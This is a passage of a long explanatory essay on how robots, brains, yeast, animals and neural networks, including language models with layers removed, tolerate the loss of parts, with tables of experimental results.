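That comparison is a little unfair to hand engineering, because nobody designed the standard gait for a robot with a missing leg. Cully and colleagues say they included that gait only as a reference. A stronger baseline would have been a set of hand-designed gaits, one for each missing leg, with Hannibal's method of choosing between them. The experiment shows that adapting works much better than keeping the same gait, but it doesn't show that a search works better than a good contingency plan for damage that engineers expect.

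### What did the work

The researchers removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran these tests in simulation, with each of the robot's legs removed in turn, because months of testing would have worn out the real robot.

| Method | Speed after 17 tests (m/s) | Speed after 150 tests (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choices from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
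| Guided search of the map, without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Guided search of all possible gaits, without the map | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The map made the largest difference. Even a robot that picked gaits from it at random reached about four fifths of the full method's speed after 17 tests, while random search without the map found nothing that worked. The robot's ability to recover from damage therefore came mostly from the variety of gaits that a computer had prepared beforehand. Tests on the damaged robot were still essential because the map was made for an intact body and could not show which gaits would still work.

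The map also has a limited scope. The researchers applied the method to a robotic arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin, and damaged it in 14 ways. The arm succeeded in every run for 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs for the other two, because the map did not contain the movements that would have compensated for them. In simulation, the walking robot coped well with slopes of up to 10 degrees but did worse on steeper ones.

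People still made many of the decisions. They chose a six-legged body, which can tolerate losing a leg because it can keep three feet on the ground while it moves the other two. They also wrote the simulator and set how far performance had to drop before the search started. The way they described gaits mattered less, since the method worked about as well with six measures drawn at random from a list of 63.

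The researchers measured success by the distance walked forwards in five seconds. A robot carrying a fragile load would need a different measure. When some gaits flipped the robot over, the camera gave absurd distances, so they added a rule that scored these as zero. The robot relied on the camera to compare gaits, which makes the camera a likely single point of failure. If the camera had been damaged instead of a leg, the search could have settled on a bad gait.

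Ferrell's objection still partly holds, because a search of eight gaits may include several that fail. A small six-legged robot can fail on a laboratory floor without much harm, but Atlas could not have risked eight possible falls on the stairs. Trial and error covers more kinds of fault when failed attempts do little harm, but diagnosis is safer for faults that engineers have foreseen. A robot could use both, starting with a planned response and searching only if that did not help.

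### Lost limbs and failed motors since then

Later researchers tried to make recovery less disruptive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a follow-up called reset-free trial and error, which also prepares a map in advance but lets the robot learn while it continues towards its goal, without returning to a starting position after each test. The paper's own method returns to diagnosis, using a neural network to identify the damage from a single attempt at walking. A control policy trained on many kinds of simulated damage then takes over.

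Training with simulated damage has since become common. The simulator weakens or locks motors at random while a neural network learns to walk, so the network learns to adjust within a few steps instead of having to search after the damage occurs. In 2025, researchers at KAIST presented DreamFLEX, a controller that estimates which joints of a four-legged robot have failed and changes its walk accordingly. They tested it in simulation and on a real robot, including on rough ground. The problem is harder with four legs than with six because a four-legged robot that has lost the use of one leg must balance on two feet or fewer whenever it takes a step.

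Engineers no longer write the response to each fault in such systems, but they still choose which faults the robot trains with. A controller trained with locked and weakened motors may not cope with a bent leg or a misaligned camera. To measure how steeply performance falls, testers would have to include kinds of damage absent from training, and several failures at once.

Two-legged robots have also become better at getting up. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025), Xialin He and colleagues used simulation to train a controller that let a humanoid stand up from its front or back on surfaces including slopes, grass and snow. They observed that such controllers are hard to design by hand because a robot can land in so many positions. Their robot was much smaller and lighter than the 2015 Atlas, which makes both the fall and the recovery easier, and it was undamaged.

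Atkeson and colleagues warned that robotics laboratories had produced many convincing videos before 2015, but most robots did poorly once somebody else controlled the test. That warning is still useful for judging newer demonstrations of robots that keep walking with a disabled leg. No contest on the scale of the DARPA finals has yet tested how many robots can finish the course after referees break a part of each one.

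## Brains and animals with parts missing

The six-legged robot kept about half its speed after losing two legs. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and most of these children can walk and speak a few years later. Recoveries like these are the best-known support for the idea that natural intelligence copes with damage better than machines do. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) draw a similar contrast in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, arguing that animals use general knowledge to master unfamiliar situations, whereas a few changed pixels can ruin the performance of a program that plays video games.

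### Six adults with one hemisphere

A hemispherectomy removes one cerebral hemisphere, while a hemispherotomy leaves it in place but cuts its connections to the rest of the brain. Both operations are a last resort for seizures that start in one hemisphere and do not respond to drugs. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, tested six adults who had lost a hemisphere as children. The average score in the general population is 100 on both scales in the table.

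| Hemisphere removed | Age at surgery | Age when tested | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 months | 21 | 91 | 72 |
| Right | 4 years | 20 | 109 | 95 |
| Left | 6 years | 22 | 101 | 95 |
| Right | 7 years | 29 | 105 | 74 |
| Left | 8 years | 22 | 109 | 89 |
| Right | 11 years | 31 | 118 | 86 |

Their verbal scores averaged 105.5, slightly better than normal. Their scores for perceptual organisation, which involves reasoning about shapes and patterns, averaged 85, and only about one person in six scores lower. The operation also typically weakens one side of the body and removes half the field of vision.

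The researchers scanned the six while they rested, to see which regions of the brain became active together. Within each of seven known networks, the connections were about as strong as in 1,482 healthy people. Connections between networks were unusually strong, and Kliemann and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how the brain had reorganised itself.

Later scans make that interpretation less certain. A conference abstract, *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere*, reports similar networks in surgically disconnected hemispheres, which could no longer control speech or movement. The connections between networks were even stronger there than in the working hemisphere. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, also found that one of these networks stays active after disconnection.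 Normal-looking networks therefore don't explain why the patients can do so much.

### What 80 per cent accuracy means

Neuroscience News' *Word and Face Recognition Can Be Adequately Supported With Half a Brain* describes a larger experiment by Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues. Forty people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood briefly saw two words, such as "soap" and "soup", or two faces, and judged whether the pair matched. They averaged more than 80 per cent correct, less than 10 per cent below people with whole brains. It made no difference which hemisphere they had lost, although in adults the left usually specialises in words and the right in faces.

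In Pitt Med's *Overheard*, the researchers call it shocking that people with 50 per cent of a brain perform at 80 per cent. The comparison is misleading because somebody who guessed every time would be right half the time. If a person recognises a share *k* of the pairs and guesses the rest,

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2

Suppose people with whole brains score 90 per cent and patients score 82 per cent. These figures are invented but fall within the reported range. Then *k* is 80 per cent for the first group and 64 per cent for the patients, so the patients have lost a fifth of the ability, which is still much less than half.

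Some abilities survive at the expense of others. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* (Bisten, Grün and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 people after a hemispherotomy. Neuropsychologists call it "crowding" when language takes over tissue that would otherwise have served nonverbal abilities. Bisten and colleagues took a verbal IQ at least 10 points above the nonverbal IQ as evidence of crowding. People who met this criterion had a median verbal IQ of 85.5 and a median nonverbal IQ of 64.5. For the others, the medians were 71.5 and 73.5, so a single average score would hide the trade-off.

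### Patients with worse outcomes

The 22 people in that study scored much lower than Kliemann's six. Caltech's *Patients Missing One Brain Hemisphere Show Surprisingly Intact Neural Connections* describes those six as having "optimal outcomes". Even the 22 were a selected group, since nine others could not complete the scans.

The best evidence on ordinary outcomes is *Determinants of Functional Outcome after Pediatric Hemispherotomy* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2023), which followed 455 children from five epilepsy centres for an average of five years. At the last follow-up, 77 per cent could walk unaided and 68 per cent could speak, but only 8 per cent could deliberately grasp with the affected hand. At least 199 had severe intellectual impairment. Outcomes vary widely even within one small series. In *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, six patients (26 per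 cent) had cognitive impairments that ruled out social integration, while two others had finished university and held driving licences.

The hemisphere that surgeons removed already worked badly, and its seizures disturbed the other one, so these figures don't measure what happens when a healthy brain loses half its tissue. Removing it was partly like disconnecting a faulty sensor from Hannibal, the walking robot that ignored sensors that had become unreliable. *Motor Recovery After a Hemispherectomy*, a review by Bergeron, Barthélemy and colleagues (2026), discusses a group of 115 children, all but one of whom had movement problems before the operation. Afterwards, the weakness on one side of the body was unchanged in 54 per cent, worse in 36 per cent and better in 10 per cent.

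### Lashley's rats

In the 1920s, the American psychologist Karl Lashley systematically damaged the brains of healthy animals. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* describes one of his experiments, in which 19 rats learned their way through a maze. Lashley then destroyed between 14 and 50 per cent of each rat's cortex and tested whether it remembered the route. He concluded that memory was spread across the whole brain.

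According to the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, Lashley found across a long series of experiments that the location of brain damage did not matter but the amount did, especially in difficult mazes. He called these findings equipotentiality and mass action, respectively. Together they describe a nearly ideal case of graceful degradation.

The psychologist Walter Hunter offered a different explanation in 1930. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. If each of these depended on a separate quarter of the cortex and helped equally, losing one quarter would remove one source of information and losing half would remove two. Performance would then depend on the size of the damage and not its location, even though no part of the cortex could do another's job. Lashley's mazes could not easily distinguish this arrangement from one in which all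 parts of the cortex were interchangeable. Later experimenters found that rats forgot a maze after damage to the medial frontal or parietal cortex, but not after damage to the other areas they tested.

Memory researchers have kept part of his conclusion. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* credits his experiments with supporting the view that a memory depends on several connected circuits rather than a single location. But researchers can now also identify some of the cells involved. *The Emergent Engram* describes methods for labelling the cells that are active while an animal learns. In 2009, Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues killed a small group of amygdala cells that had probably helped mice store a particular fear, and the mice stopped showing that fear. Killing a similar number of random cells in the same region did not have this effect, so it mattered which cells died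 as well as how many.

### Spare capacity and feedback: Parkinson's disease

Brains work with parts that fail all the time. Zador and colleagues note that some synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, transmit as few as one in ten of the signals that reach them. If 22 such synapses carry the same signal and fail independently, at least one transmits it with a probability of

1 − 0.9²² = 90 per cent

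With 44 synapses, the figure is 99 per cent. The extra synapses are spare capacity, on the same principle as Ariane's second guidance unit but with many more copies. A circuit that already copes with this much random failure will often tolerate the permanent loss of a few connections too.

Parkinson's disease kills many brain cells before it visibly affects movement. The cells are in the substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain that supplies other regions with the dopamine they need to control movement. Textbooks long said that by the time tremor, stiffness and slowness appeared, patients had lost 50 to 70 per cent of these cells and about 80 per cent of the dopamine in the region they supply. In a 2010 review, Hsiao-Chun Cheng, Christina Ulane and Robert Burke re-examined the cell counts and put the loss at only about 30 per cent beyond what ageing alone would cause. The loss of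 the cells' endings, which release the dopamine, was greater, at more than half. Many patients have other symptoms years earlier, such as losing their sense of smell or acting out their dreams.

One explanation for the delay is feedback control, in which a system measures and corrects its own output. Dopamine cells have receptors that detect the dopamine around them and reduce further release. When many cells die and the dopamine level drops, the receptors limit release less, so the surviving cells release more. With fewer cells to reabsorb it, the dopamine also lasts longer. Suppose, for illustration, that each surviving cell can raise its output to at most 2.5 times the normal level.

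| Cells lost | Total output without feedback | Total output with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 25% |

With feedback, losing up to 60 per cent of the cells has no effect on output. After that, losing each further tenth of the cells lowers output by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 without feedback. Feedback therefore hides the loss of reserves, as do the spare components that Avižienis and colleagues warned about.

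Erwan Bezard, Christian Gross and Jonathan Brotchie disputed in 2003 that dopamine cells do most of the compensating. They argued from experiments with monkeys that the surviving cells increase their output too late to explain the delay, and proposed that other parts of the movement circuit adjust first. If they are right, the table describes the wrong part of the brain, though the pattern of a long delay followed by a decline could still be right.

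### Different parts that do the same job

Spare copies can all fail from the same cause. Degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job, offers some protection against this. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, compares a boat with two engines, which has redundancy, to one with sails and oars, which has degeneracy. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines, but a lack of wind does not affect the oars. Similarly, according to *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness and evolution, identical biological parts help only with a narrow range of problems, such as the failure of one copy or a rise in demand.

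Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally brought degeneracy to wide attention in *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems* (2001). As *Multistability and metastability* summarises, their examples range from the genetic code to the many ways people can communicate the same message. They also argued that degeneracy is necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it. Part of the reasoning is that an exact spare that an organism never needs can collect harmful mutations without penalty. Two different parts that share one function but also have jobs of their own are more likely to last, because losing either does some immediate harm.

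Children who have lost a hemisphere depend on overlaps like this when they walk. Each half of the brain mainly controls the opposite side of the body, through a long bundle of fibres from the cortex to the spinal cord. Bergeron and colleagues explain that other routes run through the brainstem, some of which receive signals from both hemispheres. These routes are good enough for walking but not for precise finger movements, which is probably why many of Ramantani's patients could walk but few could grasp.

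In 1968, Donald Lawrence and Henricus Kuypers tested the routes separately in monkeys. After they cut the main bundle on both sides, the animals were limp at first but gradually walked and climbed again, though they never recovered fine hand movements. When the researchers then cut one group of brainstem pathways, the animals could still grasp but moved about very badly. Cutting a different group took away grasping and climbing but not walking. The routes could therefore only partly substitute for one another.

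Circuits with different settings can also behave identically. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes the neuroscientist Eve Marder's work on a small group of cells that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Two computer models of this circuit, with different connection strengths and cell properties, produce the same rhythm, and recordings show that real animals vary too. These differences matter under stress. When Marder's laboratory warmed the circuits of individual crabs well above their normal temperatures, the rhythms broke down in different ways, and nothing at ordinary temperatures had indicated which circuits would fail first.

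### Relearning, and the value of an early start

Feedback can start to work at once, but relearning takes practice. Varadkar and Tisdall (2016), in *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, summarise a French study of six children who had their left hemispheres disconnected between the ages of four and eight. Four already had severe language problems. Their understanding of speech returned to normal after 3 to 8.3 years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences.

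Age matters most for abilities that depend on connections the brain discards as it matures. At birth, each hemisphere has many fibres that could control the same side of the body as well as the opposite one. Most of the same-side connections disappear over the following months, but if one hemisphere is damaged before then, the other keeps more of them. In one group of 102 patients that Bergeron and colleagues review, 25 could grasp after surgery, and all 25 had the original damage before or around birth. The timing of the damage seems to have mattered more than the timing of the operation, because the brain had begun to reorganise years before surgery.

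In 1937 the Chinese psychologist Yu-Chuan Tsang removed half the cortex from newborn rats and later trained them in a maze. *Looking at nerves, seeing the mind* reports that his results supported the view that brain damage in infancy is far less serious than damage in adulthood. But adults can also recover some abilities. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a middle-aged man who functioned well six years after surgeons disconnected most of one hemisphere following a massive stroke. This one case doesn't show how often adults recover so well.

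### Deleting genes from yeast

Researchers have deleted nearly every gene in baker's yeast one at a time, which they cannot do with the parts of a brain. Around 2000, a group of laboratories made thousands of strains, each lacking one of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes. The yeast could still grow in a rich laboratory broth after about four fifths of the deletions.

A strain may survive losing a gene for at least three reasons. A second, similar gene may do the same job. The cell may get the same result through a different chemical pathway, which is a case of degeneracy. Or the cell may not have needed the gene in that broth. Deleting genes in pairs helps to distinguish these possibilities. If two similar genes back each other up, losing either one does little harm, but losing both is damaging. If the backup is an alternative pathway, the damage appears when the gene is deleted along with an unrelated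 gene on that pathway.

Zhenglong Gu and colleagues estimated in 2003 that duplicate genes account for at least a quarter of the gene deletions that have no visible effect. A year later, Balázs Papp, Csaba Pál and Laurence Hurst used a computer model of yeast's metabolism to compare all three explanations.

| Why the cell seems not to need the gene | Share of seemingly dispensable genes |
|---|---|
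| Needed only in other conditions | 37–68% |
| A duplicate gene compensates | 15–28% |
| The cell reroutes its chemistry | 4–17% |

The largest group has no backup. A yeast cell without the gene GAL1 grows normally on glucose but cannot grow if its only food is the sugar galactose. In 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains under more than a thousand chemical and environmental stresses, and 97 per cent of the deletions affected growth in at least one of them. The original result had greatly overstated yeast's tolerance of missing parts, just as weak tests raised the survival rate of random edits to programs. The model covers only metabolism, so the proportions may differ for other genes and need not hold for brains.

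### Small injuries that abolish an ability

A stroke that destroys a few cubic centimetres of an adult's brain can harm reading more than losing an entire hemisphere in childhood. People with pure alexia can no longer read normally but can still write, and may be unable to read what they have just written. *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions*, a study of strokes at the back of the brain, cites earlier research linking this condition to one area on the underside of the left hemisphere, or to its connections. Six patients in the study had trouble recognising words but not objects or faces. Three of them had damage only in the right hemisphere, though their problems were milder, so reading doesn't depend entirely on the left.

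An injury does the most harm where many pathways run close together. Nearly all the fibres that carry commands for movement pass through the front of the pons, a part of the brainstem about as wide as a thumb. Engineers would call it a single point of failure. A stroke there can cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person is fully awake but can move only their eyes. Most of the brain is undamaged, but its commands no longer reach the body.

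Alexia is different because the patient loses the ability to read but can still recognise faces, hold conversations and cook dinner. Thórisson found this behaviour missing in his robots.

### Turtles under street lamps, and a wasp with a cricket

Animals can also fail abruptly without any injury. Sea turtles usually hatch at night and crawl towards the brightest, lowest part of the horizon, away from the dark outlines of dunes and plants. On a natural beach this takes them to the sea. On a beach with street lamps or hotels behind it, many crawl inland and die of exhaustion or dehydration, or are run over by cars. These turtles illustrate the scope claim in an animal, because they are healthy and the beach differs from a natural one in a single respect. Coastal towns deal with the problem by changing the environment, shading or switching off their lamps during the hatching season.

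The digger wasp *Sphex* is a more famous but much weaker example. It paralyses a cricket as food for its young, drags it to its burrow and leaves it at the entrance while it checks inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the check, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, it will do this for ever. Writers on the mind have often used the wasp as a model of mindless, program-like behaviour.

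In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story to its origins and found it overstated. It goes back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who once moved a wasp's cricket about 40 times with the same result. But Fabre also tested wasps from another colony, which took the cricket straight inside after two or three repetitions. Keijzer criticises later writers for repeating the first observation and dropping the second. Even the first wasp coped in one sense, since it recovered its cricket every time and its routine wasted effort only because someone kept interfering.

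### Robust yet fragile

The turtles' rule works on dark beaches in most weather and fails under lamps that did not exist when it evolved. In papers from 1999 onwards, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle developed a general explanation for this pattern called highly optimised tolerance. They argued that tuning a system to cope with common disturbances, whether by design or evolution, makes it "robust, yet fragile", so that it handles those disturbances very well but is unusually vulnerable to rare ones or to flaws in its own protection.

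Their best-known model is a forest in which a manager cuts firebreaks. Each firebreak means fewer trees, so the manager puts most of them where lightning often strikes. The forest then produces a lot of timber and most fires stay small, but a spark where lightning is rare can burn a huge area.

A simpler version of the argument shows where the fragility comes from. Suppose a system has 11 units of protection to divide between two kinds of disturbance, and *r* units against one kind reduce the damage from each such disturbance to 1/*r*. If one kind is 100 times as common as the other, average damage is lowest when 10 units protect against the common kind and 1 against the rare kind, a ratio of √100 to 1.

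| | Even split | Optimised split |
|---|---|---|
| Units against the common / rare kind | 5.5 / 5.5 | 10 / 1 |
| Damage from one common disturbance | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Damage from one rare disturbance | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Average damage in the usual conditions | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Average damage if both become equally common | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The optimised system suffers 40 per cent less damage than the other while conditions stay the same, but three times as much if they change. The calculation is the same whether an engineer or natural selection divided the units. Ariane's shutdown rule suited random hardware faults but not a shared programming error. An immune system that attacks infections quickly can also attack the body's own tissues.

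The trade-off arises because the total number of units is fixed. With 22 units in the same ratio, both kinds of disturbance would do half as much damage, so a system can become more robust in every respect if it has more units. The theory also does not show that a particular organism is optimal. Natural selection may have left an animal with a weakness that it could have avoided without giving up anything else.

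### Is the comparison fair?

The usual comparison is between a recovered brain and a program that has just broken. The French children needed years to regain normal understanding of speech, and they had help from parents, teachers and therapists. If XCON lost half its rules, its maintainers could restore them from a backup in an afternoon, which is impossible with a brain. Without outside help, most hand-written systems would never recover, whereas an injured animal can sometimes relearn alone. Anyone comparing the two therefore has to specify how much time and help each one gets.

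Researchers can also study adaptation only in people and animals that survive their injuries. Reading tests given after a stroke leave out the patients who died. The dog that walks on three legs probably has an owner who feeds it, while a wild animal with a serious brain injury often starves or is killed by a predator before anyone can observe how well it adapts.

Animals have another advantage, which is that they evolved to tolerate common injuries. Their ancestors were injured, infected and short of food for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection favoured those that could cope. In that sense, a three-legged dog is operating within its design scope, whereas nobody asked MYCIN's developers for a program that worked with missing rules. This objection to comparing animals with programs is weaker for hemispherectomy. Hardly any of our ancestors can have survived the loss of a hemisphere,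 so selection cannot have prepared the brain for it specifically. The recovery must be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other reasons, such as a young brain's capacity to organise itself through experience. This supports Thórisson's view that systems which organise themselves can cope with damage nobody foresaw.

People also tend to compare parts of very different sizes. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and can lose one without any effect, but losing a cell is closer to losing one bit of a program's memory than to losing its speech recogniser. The nearest equivalent to removing one of 80 modules is destroying a whole functional area, as in alexia. The brain then loses that function, but it still does better than the program because the damage usually stays local.

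Comparing brains with expert systems shows what kinds of tolerance are possible, but it is poor evidence that writing a system by hand makes it brittle, because brains differ from expert systems in their number of parts, their history and their time to recover, as well as in having no programmer. Artificial neural networks allow a closer test, because researchers can delete a chosen share of a network's connections and measure its performance before and after any retraining.

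## Neural networks with parts removed

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued that neural networks, which consist of simple connected units, degrade gracefully when some of their parts are missing or when the input is incomplete or partly wrong. They called their approach parallel distributed processing. It is a form of connectionism, which places knowledge in the strengths of connections instead of in written rules. They thought this tolerance followed from how the network stores what it has learned, so nobody has to program it separately.

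### Two memories in the same connections

One of their examples links the sight of an object to its smell. Four units represent the sight and four the smell, each with a value of +1 or −1. A rose has the sight +1, −1, −1, +1 and the smell −1, −1, +1, +1. Each sight unit connects to each smell unit, which makes 16 connections. To store the rose, the network gives each connection a strength equal to a quarter of the product of the two values it joins. To recall the smell, each smell unit multiplies each sight value by the strength of its connection and adds the results. For the first smell unit, all four results are −0.25, so the total is −1, which matches the first value of the rose's smell.

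The same connections can also store a steak, whose sight and smell are both −1, +1, −1, +1. The network adds the strengths for the steak to those for the rose. Half the connections cancel to zero, and the other eight end up at +0.5 or −0.5, with two leading to each smell unit.

| Connections removed | Smell recalled for the rose | Smell recalled for the steak |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
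| One that leads to the first smell unit | −0.5, −1, +1, +1 | −0.5, +1, −1, +1 |
| Both that lead to the first smell unit | 0, −1, +1, +1 | 0, +1, −1, +1 |

Removing one of the eight working connections reduces the total strength of each memory by an eighth but leaves every sign correct. If two connections fail at random, there is a one in seven chance that both lead to the same unit, in which case a quarter of each smell disappears. By contrast, losing one card from a two-card index erases one memory completely and leaves the other intact.

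The network tolerates damage because it spreads each memory over many connections. Learning is not essential to this, since a person could work out the 16 strengths on paper and get the same result. Not all networks spread their memories this way. Another example from 1986 stored facts about the members of two invented gangs, with one unit for each person. It coped well with a partly wrong description of somebody, but removing the unit for a man called Lance would have erased its record of him.

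### A damaged network that reads

In 1991, Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice deliberately damaged a larger network to try to explain deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain injury in which a person may read "river" aloud as "ocean". *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the network as having 28 units for letters in particular positions, 40 intermediate units, and 68 units for features of meaning, such as having legs or being found on farms. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pushed a rough pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. After about 1,000 rounds of training, the network produced the right meaning for all 40 words in its vocabulary, which were short names of animals, foods, body parts and indoor or outdoor objects.

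The researchers then removed units or connections at random, or added random noise to the connection strengths. They counted the network's output as an answer only if it was close to one word's meaning and clearly further from all the others. Otherwise they recorded no answer.

The wrong answers fell into four types. If the word was "cat", "cot" was a visual error, "dog" an error of meaning, "rat" both, and "mug" neither. With one exception, every kind of damage produced the first three types more often than random choices from the vocabulary would have. Damage near the letter units led to more visual errors, and damage near the meaning units led to more errors of meaning. The clean-up process helps to explain the mixture, because damage shifts the network's rough starting pattern and the clean-up units may then pull it towards a neighbouring meaning.

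| Connections removed | Words right | No answer, but closest to the right category | No answer, but closest to the right word within its category |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those from the meaning units to the clean-up units | 40% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| 30% of those from the letter units to the intermediate units | 35.3% | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| Expected by chance | – | 20% | 12.5% |

(The last two columns cover only the trials in which the network gave no answer.)

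After 30 per cent of one set of connections was removed, the network got only 35 per cent of the words right, compared with the 70 per cent expected from a proportional loss. By that measure it was fairly brittle, but it had lost less information than the score implies, because its failed attempts often still indicated the right category. An earlier, smaller network by Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski did much better under lighter damage. Removing one of its 20 intermediate units caused errors in only 1.4 per cent of responses.

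These near misses also depended on the 68 features, which Hinton and Shallice wrote themselves and assigned so that things in the same category would usually have similar patterns. If they had given each word a random pattern, "dog" would have been no closer to "cat" than "mug" was.

### Whether a rule system could tolerate damage too

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionists were wrong to credit their approach for resistance to damage, which depends on how a system is physically built, not on whether it follows rules. A rule system could spread each stored symbol over a wide area, for example with optical storage, so that damage to one spot would not erase any particular rule.

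Ordinary computer storage supports them. Suppose a company keeps XCON's 6,200 rules on four disks and uses a fifth for a checksum, from which software can reconstruct the contents of any one disk that fails. The first disk failure loses no rules, whereas the rose and steak network gets weaker as soon as it loses one working connection. But if a second disk fails before anyone has replaced the first, at least a quarter of the rules are lost.

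Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that networks fail gracefully because similar things have similar codes, and that spreading information out is not enough. Suppose a system stores "cat" as 1110, "dog" as 1100 and "mug" as 0001, and then loses the third digit of every code. It can no longer tell a cat from a dog, but it won't mistake either for a mug. If the designer had given the code 1100 to "mug" instead, the same damage would make cats and mugs indistinguishable. Storing copies of the codes on spare disks would delay this mistake, but the system would still confuse two dissimilar things once the copies were damaged too.

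This reply explains the reading network's errors better than Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does. It does not show that rule systems are incapable of such errors, since a designer can choose similar codes by hand, as Hinton and Shallice did. The rules would also have to respond to partial matches. Fodor and Pylyshyn had suggested that rules could fire according to continuously varying quantities, and MYCIN's certainty factors already worked somewhat like this. Chater and Oaksford objected that the rules' behaviour would then depend on their implementation, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had wanted to keep separate, and asked why programmers were not already running their software this way if tolerance was so easy to add. Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that rule systems can be made tolerant still holds in principle, but in 1990 its defenders had few working systems to cite.

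Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that a network can spread a memory over many units while one small piece of hardware holds all of those units. This matters for today's language models, which companies often divide among several processors. If one processor fails, the model normally stops, even if it would have worked tolerably well with that processor's layers deleted in software. The experiments below delete parts in software, so they measure the tolerance of the network, not of the machines that run it.

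### Language models without some of their layers

A large language model passes each piece of text through dozens of layers, one after another. This looks like the kind of chain in which a single missing stage stops everything. But the layers have residual connections, which means that each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. If *x* is the list of numbers that reaches a layer and *f*(*x*) is what the layer calculates, the next layer receives

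*x* + *f*(*x*)

If someone removes the layer, the next one receives *x*, which differs somewhat from its input in training but has the same format and contains everything the earlier layers added. For example, if four layers add 3, −1, 2 and 4 to a starting value of 10, the total is 18. Without the third layer it is 16, which is wrong but close. In a real model, removing a layer can also change what later layers add, because that depends on the numbers they receive.

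In 2016, Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie tested the importance of residual connections in image classifiers. Deleting any one layer from a network without these connections reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing, while deleting most single layers from a network with them made little difference. Both networks had learned from the same pictures, so learning alone did not make the second network tolerant of missing layers.

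Recent experiments on language models had similar results, though these depend heavily on which layer is missing. Some experiments use perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) removed single layers from LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers. *No Free Swap* (2026) looked for expendable layers by exchanging layers and measuring how much the model's predictions changed.

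| Model | Layers removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Any one of 21 out of the 31 tested | Perplexity rose by less than 0.5 |
| GPT-2-Medium | Layer 5 | Average accuracy fell by 1.6% |
| GPT-2-Medium | Layer 0, the first | Average accuracy fell by 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 of 36 | The model kept 80.7% of its original accuracy |

Qwen3-8B kept slightly less than the 86 per cent of its accuracy that a proportional loss would have left. The real loss was probably greater, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. The smallest figure in the table is also uncertain, since it is based on 200 questions per task.

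The first layer of GPT-2-Medium matters far more than the sixth, probably because every later layer depends on it. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in DistilBERT, a small language model further trained to pick out names in text. Damaging connections in an early layer hurt its performance more than damaging them in a late one.

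### Do later layers make up for missing ones?

The residual connection lets information get past a removed layer, but later layers may also do some of that layer's work. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind disabled a language model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, one at a time. They found that another layer often compensated, even though nobody had trained the model to cope with missing layers.

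Such compensation seems to have limits. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) removed groups of layers from models in four families. Removing two neighbouring groups together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, but this extra effect disappeared for groups far apart. If later layers' repairs were responsible, the extra effect should have depended on how much of the missing contribution those layers restored. Its correlation with the amount restored was only 0.17, compared with 0.72 for the distance between the groups.

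Another possible explanation is that neighbouring layers do similar work, so that one can partly compensate for the loss of the other until both are removed. Biologists found the same pattern when they deleted pairs of similar genes from yeast. The evidence for this explanation was reasonably good in two of the four models, weak in the third and absent in the fourth. A test that removes one layer at a time will therefore make some models look safer than they are.

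The choice of layers also depends on what the model has to do. The same researchers compared several methods of removing a quarter of a Llama model. After two methods that cut a block of deep layers, the model scored about 70 per cent on WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers to each question. After a method that chose layers by how well the remaining ones predicted Wikipedia text, it scored 54.4 per cent, hardly better than guessing. When the researchers changed that method to choose layers by performance on tasks, the score rose to 67.6 per cent.

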